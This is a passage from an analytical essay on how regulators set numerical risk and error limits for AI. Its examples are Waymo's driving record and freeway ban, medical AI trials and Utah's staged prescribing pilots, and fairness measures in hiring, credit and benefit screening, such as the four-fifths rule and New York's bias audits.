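Waymo has also tried to model the better driver directly. In 2022 its researchers simulated a small set of real fatal crashes from Arizona, replacing the driver who had to react with their software. The software avoided 75 per cent of the collisions, while a model of a human who is always sober and attentive avoided 62.5 per cent. This comparison is closer to the British baseline than the road data are, but Waymo created both the software and the human model.

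Another objection is that the 270 million miles include several generations of software, so a new version could be worse than its predecessors without changing the overall average much. The miles were also driven mostly in a few American cities with mild weather. They are therefore weak evidence about driving on a Norfolk lane in fog, and would rightly get little weight there under Principle 10.

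The largest gap in the evidence is on deaths. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads, so average drivers would be expected to have about three in 270 million. A fleet no safer than average would still have one death or none about a fifth of the time. Given the injury figures, Waymo's cars probably also kill fewer people, but not necessarily 82 per cent fewer. A rare failure at high speed could add several deaths while hardly changing the number of injuries.

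### A limit for freeways only

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets, according to Fortune.

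A crash rate would not have revealed this problem, because there were no crashes. Checking the vehicles against Britain's draft principles would have, since these require vehicles to comply with temporary restrictions such as roadworks and to respond safely to the emergency services. The episode is good evidence for judging behaviour as well as outcomes, even for a fleet with a long record. It also shows why an overall average is a poor guide to any one setting. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, after years on city streets, so its overall record mostly reflects street driving.

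California responded to the problem by narrowing the operating conditions, which removed the rides where a mistake would happen at the highest speed and kept the ones supported by the best evidence. If it had stopped the whole service, many of those half a million weekly rides would have gone to human drivers, who, according to Waymo's figures, have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile.

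That works only if the fault is limited to freeway driving. City streets also have roadworks and police officers, and the same software handles them. A regulator that leaves the city service running needs evidence that the cars recognise closures there, or that their mistakes at 25 miles an hour do much less harm.

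## Medical AI: limits by type of error and by stage of use

Medical software can miss a disease or report one that isn't there. These errors harm people in different ways, so a regulator needs to count at least these two types separately, whereas it can judge driverless cars largely by counting crashes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, so medicine offers more worked examples of risk limits than most fields.

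### How device makers set their criteria

ISO 14971, the medical device standard whose structure prEN 18228 follows, also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. Management's policy for deciding this must take account of the law, the state of the art and the concerns of patients and others. The criteria for each product often set a maximum probability for each severity of harm. The maker of the dose-suggesting software might choose the following limits (the figures are invented).

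| Harm to the patient | Highest acceptable probability per dose |
|---|---|
| A day of nausea | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extra days in hospital | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a wrong dose reaches a patient once in 50,000 doses and kills one in 100 of those patients. The risk of death is then 1 in 5 million per dose, twice the ceiling of 1 in 10 million. ISO 14971 ranks safer design as the first remedy, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last. If the software cannot suggest a dose above a fixed maximum, and wrong doses then kill only one in 400 of the patients who receive them, the risk falls to 1 in 20 million, which is below the ceiling.

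If no practicable measure gets the risk below the ceiling, the manufacturer may still argue, from data and published research, that the benefits outweigh the risk.

The method is also hard to apply to software, because nobody can say how often an untested combination of inputs will produce a wrong dose. ISO 14971 requires separate criteria for risks whose probability nobody can estimate. A common approach is to assume the fault will happen and judge the risk by how bad the result would be and what safeguards would catch the fault.

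### The regulators' matrix

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix that sorts medical software into four categories. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries. The software may inform care, drive it (by guiding the next test or treatment), or itself diagnose or treat. Category IV has the greatest impact on patients.

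| Condition | Informs care | Drives care | Diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

A symptom checker that lists possible causes of a mild rash belongs in Category I. If the same app tells somebody with chest pain whether to call an ambulance, it drives the care of a critical condition and belongs in Category III. The forum assigns software with several uses to the highest category that any of its described uses falls under, so a general symptom checker doesn't qualify for Category I just because it covers mild rashes.

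A screening aid that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist drives care, and breast cancer can kill, which suggests Category III. An autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) replaces the specialist who would have read the image, so its output has more influence on care. But the disease usually develops slowly enough to treat, so it is serious rather than critical, and the test is also in Category III.

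"Autonomous" has a narrow meaning here. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no physician reviews the image at the point of care, but the software only selects patients for referral to a specialist, who makes the final diagnosis.

These placements are judgments, and a regulator who graded breast cancer as serious would put the mammography aid in Category II. The matrix helps a regulator decide how closely to examine a product. It contains no error rates, so two products in Category III can need quite different limits.

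### Missed cancers and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Many AI tests produce a score, and the manufacturer chooses the threshold above which the test flags a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more cases of the disease but also flags more people without it.

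Suppose 10,000 people take a cancer test and 100 of them (1 per cent) have cancer. The table compares two thresholds for the same invented software.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| All errors | 218 | 995 |
| Chance that a flagged person has cancer | 29% | 9% |

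A single limit on the total error rate would favour the higher threshold, which misses four times as many cancers. A program that labelled everyone healthy would do even better under this limit, because it would be right 99 per cent of the time, but it would miss all 100 cancers.

The lower threshold finds 15 more cancers but causes 792 more false alarms, or about 53 for each extra cancer. Many people would accept that if a false alarm led to a second scan and an anxious week, but few would if it led to surgery.

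A limit on only one type of error is nearly worthless, since a provider can avoid missing any cancer by flagging everybody. With limits on both types, say 10 missed cancers and 500 false alarms per 10,000 people, neither threshold in the table meets both. If no threshold between those two meets both limits, the provider has to build better software.

The limits also depend on who takes the test. If only 10 of the 10,000 people had cancer, the lower threshold would still cause 999 false alarms but would detect only nine or ten cancers.

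### A fixed floor for an eye test

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI test that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It tests for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its trial on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff with four hours' training photographed each patient's eyes and ran the software. Expert photographers then took wider images, which specialists at a reading centre graded without seeing the software's result.

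The test's maker, IDx, funded the trial. An outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the data were final, so IDx could not adjust the threshold to suit the results.

| | Null hypothesis | Stated endpoint | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

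Abràmoff and colleagues report that the diagnostic test exceeded the endpoints they had discussed with the FDA, which were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. Their statistical test was easier to pass, because it required only that the data rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent.

The measured sensitivity is above the 85 per cent endpoint, but its confidence interval reaches down to 81.8. The trial is therefore good evidence that the test finds more than four in five cases, but weak evidence that it finds more than 85 per cent. For specificity, the whole interval is above its endpoint. Anyone who writes a limit of this kind has to say whether the measured figure or the lower end of the interval must clear it.

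The specificity floor of 77.5 per cent would have allowed the test to wrongly refer up to 22.5 per cent of the patients who did not need a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as a safety criterion, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears may not see a specialist. When the software wrongly refers a patient, the specialist can correct the mistake before any treatment. At the measured rates, testing 1,000 patients of whom 240 have the disease, roughly the trial's proportion, would result in about 31 missed cases and 71 needless referrals.

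Most of the cases the software missed were milder. On the reading centre's photographs, 38 patients had sight-threatening disease, and the software flagged 37 of them. A third limit, for severe disease alone, would make sense, though 38 patients are too few to support a strict one.

The human baseline was low. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. If a specialist's examination found 95 per cent of cases but only half of patients went, it would find 475 of every 1,000 cases. A test that found 87 per cent at a clinic where 80 per cent of patients took it would find 696. A floor of 95 per cent would have kept that test off the market. (The attendance of 80 per cent and the specialist's 95 per cent are invented.)

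An almost identical version of the software had found 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory data set, but the share missed in the clinics was about four times as large. The trial used a stricter reference, which included wider photographs that could show disease outside the software's view, and newly trained staff took the pictures. A provider that meets a limit with laboratory images may therefore not meet the same limit in a clinic.

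### No more than 20 per cent worse: mammography in Sweden

IDx-DR had to beat fixed figures, whereas a Swedish trial compared mammography screening with and without AI, which is closer to the French "at least as good" rule. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one or the other. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot suspicious areas.

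The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers grow after a clear result, but others were visible at screening but missed, so the rate is a reasonable measure of the harm that screening is meant to prevent.

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20 per cent. AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out, with the usual statistical confidence, an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher than the standard method's. The standard method's rate turned out to be 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

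| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. The data are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall in interval cancers to an 18 per cent rise, so they do not establish that AI reduces them.

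The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the extra cancers were not detected simply by flagging more women, as would happen with a lower threshold.

The verdict depended as much on the size of the trial as on the software. With a quarter as many women and the same ratio, the interval would have extended to about 1.6 and the AI would have failed. Testing against a stricter margin of 5 per cent would have required about 290,000 women, assuming the same ratio. The 20 per cent margin reflects a judgment about how much possible harm to accept in return for less work for radiologists, a reduction that Gommers and colleagues also report. A country with a severe shortage of radiologists might sensibly accept a wider margin than one without. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the comparison would have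 to be with a single reader.

### Utah: loosening the limit in stages

Both trials finished before anyone relied on the results. Utah is instead letting patients use the product while doctors gradually check less of its work. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of software that issues patients' first prescriptions for acne.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software treats only adults, does not cover severe acne and prescribes no oral drugs. It must choose treatments from a preapproved list, using photographs of the face and answers to structured questions.

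| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Every prescription, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample, afterwards |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the third-stage sample as weekly. But ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company's blog post, describes a monthly sample of 10 per cent, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move up a stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

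A staged approach suits acne creams because most mistakes are reversible. A patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream, and a physician who spots a poor choice a week later can change the prescription. A wrong dose of a heart drug is much harder to correct, and a later review may come too late.

The first stage is a small test. Even 100 prescriptions without an error would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 3 per cent. That may be enough to move to a stage in which a physician still looks at every case, but it would be a poor basis for the third stage, where a 10 per cent sample would miss nine in ten wrong prescriptions unless something else revealed them. The company's chief medical adviser also told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company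 says clinicians agreed with its recommendations in more than 96 per cent of real cases.

Agreement is an awkward measure to set a limit on because it combines different types of error. Five disagreements in 100 would pass, whether they were about the strength of a cream or involved patients with something more serious than acne. The requirement of no serious adverse events is meant to catch the worst cases, but four weeks is a short time for a missed diagnosis to become apparent.

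The way the company counts also matters. An earlier Utah pilot, which the company Doctronic runs, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A summary quoted by Human Progress puts agreement at 97 per cent, counting a case as agreed if at least one of two physicians approved. A gate of 95 per cent would stop the software on one count and let it through on the other. (Nolla's first stage also has two physicians review each prescription, according to ABC News.)

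Doctronic's results separate the types of error. Reviewers thought the AI was overcautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to a physician instead of recommending renewal. That kind of error means an unnecessary appointment for the patient, whereas a wrong renewal may leave somebody on a harmful drug. A programme could reasonably tolerate far more unnecessary referrals than wrong renewals.

Utah has set a stricter agreement threshold for a pilot by another company, Legion, which also renews prescriptions. Legion's AI must hand over to a clinician any patient who shows signs of mania or suicidality. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement on Legion's first 250 requests, then more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, before monthly sampling begins. The acne software may disagree with physicians up to five times as often as Legion's may in its second phase,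 which is sensible given the harm each kind of mistake can do.

#### Who agreed to the stages

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, warning that patients who keep refilling drugs without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department's undated report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the pilot as still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request. The state's AI policy director told KSL that the state did involve board members in the acne pilot.

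The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs. This gives the company a reason to care about errors that checking a sample would miss. The agreement suspends some state rules but does not endorse the product. Federal law still applies, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needed FDA review first.

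### Changing a device after approval

Evidence from a trial or staged pilot applies only to the version tested. If Nolla retrained its model after the 400th patient, the earlier agreement figures would describe the previous model.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the FDA has had legal authority to approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer may release updates that follow it without a new submission.

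For an eye test, such a plan might allow retraining on images from new clinics, provided that the new version reached 87 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on images it had never seen. A version that missed either figure would stay in the laboratory. The plan could not extend the test to another disease such as glaucoma, because the device has to keep its intended use. (In the 2017 trial, IDx-DR did not flag 6 of 11 patients with enlarged optic disc cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, but nobody had designed it to.)

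Small losses in performance can also add up over successive updates. If each update is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates can lower sensitivity by ten points. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA originally authorised, or with a fixed floor, prevents this.

Larger changes call for a new trial. The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, later paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study the company ran at eight primary care sites in 2023, with FDA input on the endpoints. The endpoints were publicly registered on 29 March, almost four weeks after enrollment began, though ideally this would have happened before enrollment.

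Britain's Medical Devices Regulations, written in 2002, did not include a route of this kind. A manufacturer that plans a substantial change normally has to submit it to its approved body, the organisation that certified the device. In 2022 the government said it intended to introduce change control plans. In October 2023 the UK medicines regulator and its US and Canadian counterparts published principles for these plans, under which a plan should be limited in scope and based on evidence. Makers of the lowest-risk class of device, which has included many symptom checkers, certify their own products, so they have no approved body to ask about an update.

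## Hiring, credit and public benefits: limits on unequal errors

When a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, the limits must cover how errors fall on different groups as well as the separate rates of missed cases and false alarms, because a low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to a large employer, 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority (all figures here are invented). Its recruiters wrongly reject 4 per cent of each group. The employer then buys screening software that halves the number of errors.

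| Wrong rejections | Recruiters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 360 (4%) | 90 (1%) |
| Minority | 40 (4%) | 110 (11%) |
| Total | 400 (4%) | 200 (2%) |

The software passes the French GAMAB rule, which compares totals. But minority applicants are now nearly three times as likely to lose a job they deserved, and the 270 majority applicants who gain from the change cannot compensate them. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try another firm, but if many employers buy the same software, it will probably misjudge the same person at all of them.

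### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit on unequal results comes from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how employers should check their hiring tests. Under these, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

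If an employer selects 60 per cent of the men who apply and 42 per cent of the women, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.80. To reach it, the employer would have to select 48 per cent of the women.

A ratio of 0.70 does not by itself break the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a lawsuit under the Civil Rights Act. The applicant must first show that a particular hiring practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A fire service may therefore keep a test of whether recruits can carry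 a heavy hose, even if the results for women fail the four-fifths rule.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. If 20 men and 20 women apply and an employer picks 20 of the 40 at random, the ratio will fall below 0.80 about 34 per cent of the time. Chance could plausibly produce the gap between the rates of 60 and 42 per cent if each group has 50 applicants, but it becomes an unlikely explanation if each has 100. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

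With large groups the danger is the reverse. An employer that selects 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 49 per cent of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, though 1,100 fewer women get through and chance cannot explain the gap. (Under the Guidelines, agencies may still treat a difference like this as adverse impact.)

#### Why passing does not prove fairness

The four-fifths rule compares the share of applicants an employer selects from each group, but it doesn't measure whether the employer selects the right people. An employer that chose carefully among the men and drew lots among the women would still have a perfect ratio of 1.00 if it selected half of each group.

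An employer's selection rates can also pass when checked separately by sex and by race, but fail when checked by both together. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the employer selects 60 white men, 50 white women, 50 black men and 40 black women. Women's selection rate is 82 per cent of men's, and black applicants' rate is 82 per cent of white applicants'. But black women's rate is 67 per cent of white men's.

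The rule also works badly when a system imposes a burden. Suppose the earlier benefit-screening system wrongly flags 1 per cent of valid claims from citizens and 5 per cent of those from recent immigrants. It lets through 99 per cent of the citizens' valid claims and 95 per cent of the immigrants', and the ratio of 0.96 passes easily. Yet a recent immigrant's valid claim is five times as likely as a citizen's to be delayed. Anyone applying a ratio to benefits or fraud checks should use the rates of the harmful result, which in this example is a wrongful flag.

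#### The rule's legal status

The federal government is trying to abandon the Guidelines. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional, mainly because liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its chief example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was unlawful discrimination. The Office argues that employers should be liable for unequal results only when those results suggest they probably meant to discriminate, and that an employer should only have to show that its practice rationally serves a valid purpose.

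The pressure it describes is real, since the easiest way to raise a ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 is to select more people from the group with the lower selection rate, whatever their scores. But the remedy works poorly for software. A model can learn from past hiring to mark down graduates of a women's college without anyone intending it, and a test for intent would tend to miss that.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law, and a lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, said that applicants can still sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Civil Rights Act against employers, has gone further by sending the White House a plan to rescind the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.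 The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reports, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

Rescission would not bind other agencies, though the federal personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules, according to the law firm NT Lakis. It also would not change the Civil Rights Act or state law. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio to spot problems that need investigation, but it is not a legal safe harbour.

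### Why limits on unequal errors can conflict

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by limiting errors within each group, as it might for a cancer test. It would then have to choose which errors to limit, because several reasonable standards of equality cannot all be met at once.

The conflict became widely known in 2016 through COMPAS, a program that some American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, but only about 24 per cent of white defendants. The company behind it replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova,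 2017) showed mathematically why both claims could be true.

The same conflict can arise in benefit screening. Suppose half the claims from self-employed people contain a mistake, because their incomes are complicated, but only a fifth of the claims from employees do. In both groups, 80 per cent of the claims the software flags are faulty (its precision), and it catches 70 per cent of the faulty claims (its sensitivity). With 2,000 claims from each group, the numbers are as follows.

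| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 1,000 | 400 |
| Faulty claims that the software flags | 700 | 280 |
| All flags | 875 | 350 |
| Wrong flags | 175 | 70 |
| Valid claims | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The false-positive rate is the share of valid claims that the software flags. A self-employed person who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to have a payment held back as an employee who did the same, even though the software is equally precise and sensitive for both groups.

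Chouldechova's formula shows where the gap comes from. Let *b* be the share of a group's claims that are faulty, *s* the sensitivity and *v* the precision. As a share of all the group's claims, correct flags are *b* × *s*. Precision is correct flags divided by all flags, so all flags are *b* × *s* / *v*, and wrong flags are *b* × *s* × (1 − *v*) / *v*. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of valid claims, 1 − *b*, gives the false-positive rate:

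*FPR* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*.

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5 per cent for the self-employed and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 4.4 per cent for employees. Because *b* differs between the groups, the false-positive rates must differ if *v* and *s* are equal. The exceptions are software that never raises a false alarm and software that catches nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores, where the conflict disappears only if predictions are perfect or the groups have the same share of people with the predicted outcome.

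Whoever sets the limit can make any two of the three measures equal, but the third will then differ.

| Equal for both groups | What differs | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and sensitivity (70%) | False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Precision (80%) and false-positive rate (4.4%) | Sensitivity | 17.5% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (70%) and false-positive rate (17.5%) | Precision | 80% | 50% |

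Equal false-positive rates can therefore mean finding far fewer of the mistakes in self-employed people's claims, or flagging four times as many employees with valid claims. The four-fifths rule also conflicts with accuracy. Software that made no errors would let through 50 per cent of the self-employed claims and 80 per cent of the employees' claims, and would fail the rule because the ratio, 0.63, is below 0.8.

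The right measure depends on what a flag does to people. If a flag withholds money, the false-positive rate matters most, because it measures how often people who did nothing wrong are flagged. If it only prompts a call offering help with the form, missing someone who needs help is worse than calling someone who doesn't, so sensitivity matters more. A lender cares about precision because it loses money when borrowers default and loses business when it refuses people who would have repaid.

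Capping each group's error rate is often better than requiring the rates to be equal. An agency could require that the software wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of valid claims in any group. Wrongly flagging more employees could help meet an equal-rates requirement, but it would not help meet this limit. The agency would probably catch fewer faulty claims from the self-employed, and would have to decide how much money it would accept losing to protect them from wrongful flags.

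American employers also cannot legally reach every combination of error rates, because the Civil Rights Act has prohibited different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests since 1991. An employer therefore has to find a better test instead of adjusting the threshold for each group.

These calculations assume that somebody knows which claims are faulty. If officers have always checked the self-employed more closely, the records will contain a larger share of that group's mistakes, and *b* will look higher than it is. An agency can correct for this by checking a random sample of claims from both groups. An employer has a harder problem, because it never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. This is a practical reason hiring rules rely on selection rates despite their faults.

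### New York's bias audits

New York City makes employers publish such ratios. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the main duties under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the black women in the earlier example would have their own ratio.

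The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could use that figure as evidence in a lawsuit. An employer that would rather not publish can often decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. If recruiters give a software score and an interview equal weight, the employer needs no audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over this question "unfettered" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

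Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers in early 2024. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers were ignoring their duties or used no covered tool, which makes the law hard for anyone to enforce.

The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The comparison shows that the department missed faults in audits, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers skipped the audit, because all 32 companies had published something.

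The department relied mostly on complaints, and received very few. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better training and closer reviews. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to look systematically for violations that nobody had reported. This is a poor choice for a law about hiring software. A rejected applicant sees one rejection and has no way of knowing that the tool selects other groups twice as often.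 (A 2026 law from the New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders research into how such tools affect employees.)

Even a properly conducted audit may measure the wrong thing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave open whether the auditor tests the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Suppose the software passes 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and interviewers then pass the same shares of the remaining candidates. Women's pass rate divided by men's is 0.83 at each stage, but 0.69 over both stages, because the employer selects 36 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the reliability of the data and the choice of groups included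 in audits, though they sell audit software and so have an interest in a more demanding law.

### Colorado and the banks

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. Its AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in lending and housing as well as employment. The state repealed the law before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

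Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation and gives rights to the people affected, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

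Colorado's repeal removed a duty to look for discrimination before anyone sues, but not a risk limit, since the duty contained no number. General discrimination law still applies, and the new documents may help a rejected borrower use it, but the borrower will have to start the case.

American banks have long had separate guidance on checking the models they use, including those for credit scoring. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced the 2011 version. The new text is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

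American Banker reports that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance helps a bank that scores borrowers with a conventional statistical model, but not one that uses a language model to read applications, even though less is known about how language models fail. A bank that uses a language model must still comply with lending law.

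Model-risk guidance alone would not fully protect borrowers. The 2011 version mainly addressed harm to the bank, such as financial losses and a damaged reputation, and wrongly refusing a small group of good borrowers may cost a large bank almost nothing. Those borrowers depend on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending.

### Can rights be traded like accident risks?

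Some legal scholars object to the idea of an acceptable rate of discrimination. Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, argued in 2025 that the methods engineers use for accident risks do not suit fundamental rights. A car regulator can accept a new system that causes some injuries because it prevents more. But a right belongs to a particular person, so an employer cannot make up for discriminating against one applicant by treating a hundred others better than before.

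In *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks*, MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues (2024) count any interference with a fundamental right as a harm. The Dutch childcare benefits case is a well-known example of such a harm. The tax authority used a model to pick out risky applications, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for using this indicator. The use of nationality would have been discriminatory even if the model had found fraud more accurately.

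Defenders of a risk-based approach can reply that courts already weigh most rights against other interests. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit a right if it respects the right's essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate. For software that screens benefit claims, a court would ask whether preventing wrong payments is a legitimate aim, whether the software helps achieve it, whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and whether the burden on claimants outweighs the gain. Error rates bear on most of these questions, because software that is wrong about half the people it flags is harder to justify than software that is wrong about one in fifty.

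The reply shows that rights can be weighed, but it does not show that they can be added up like injuries. If random checks would find as many faulty claims with less intrusion, the software fails the necessity test however low its error rate. Absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be weighed at all.

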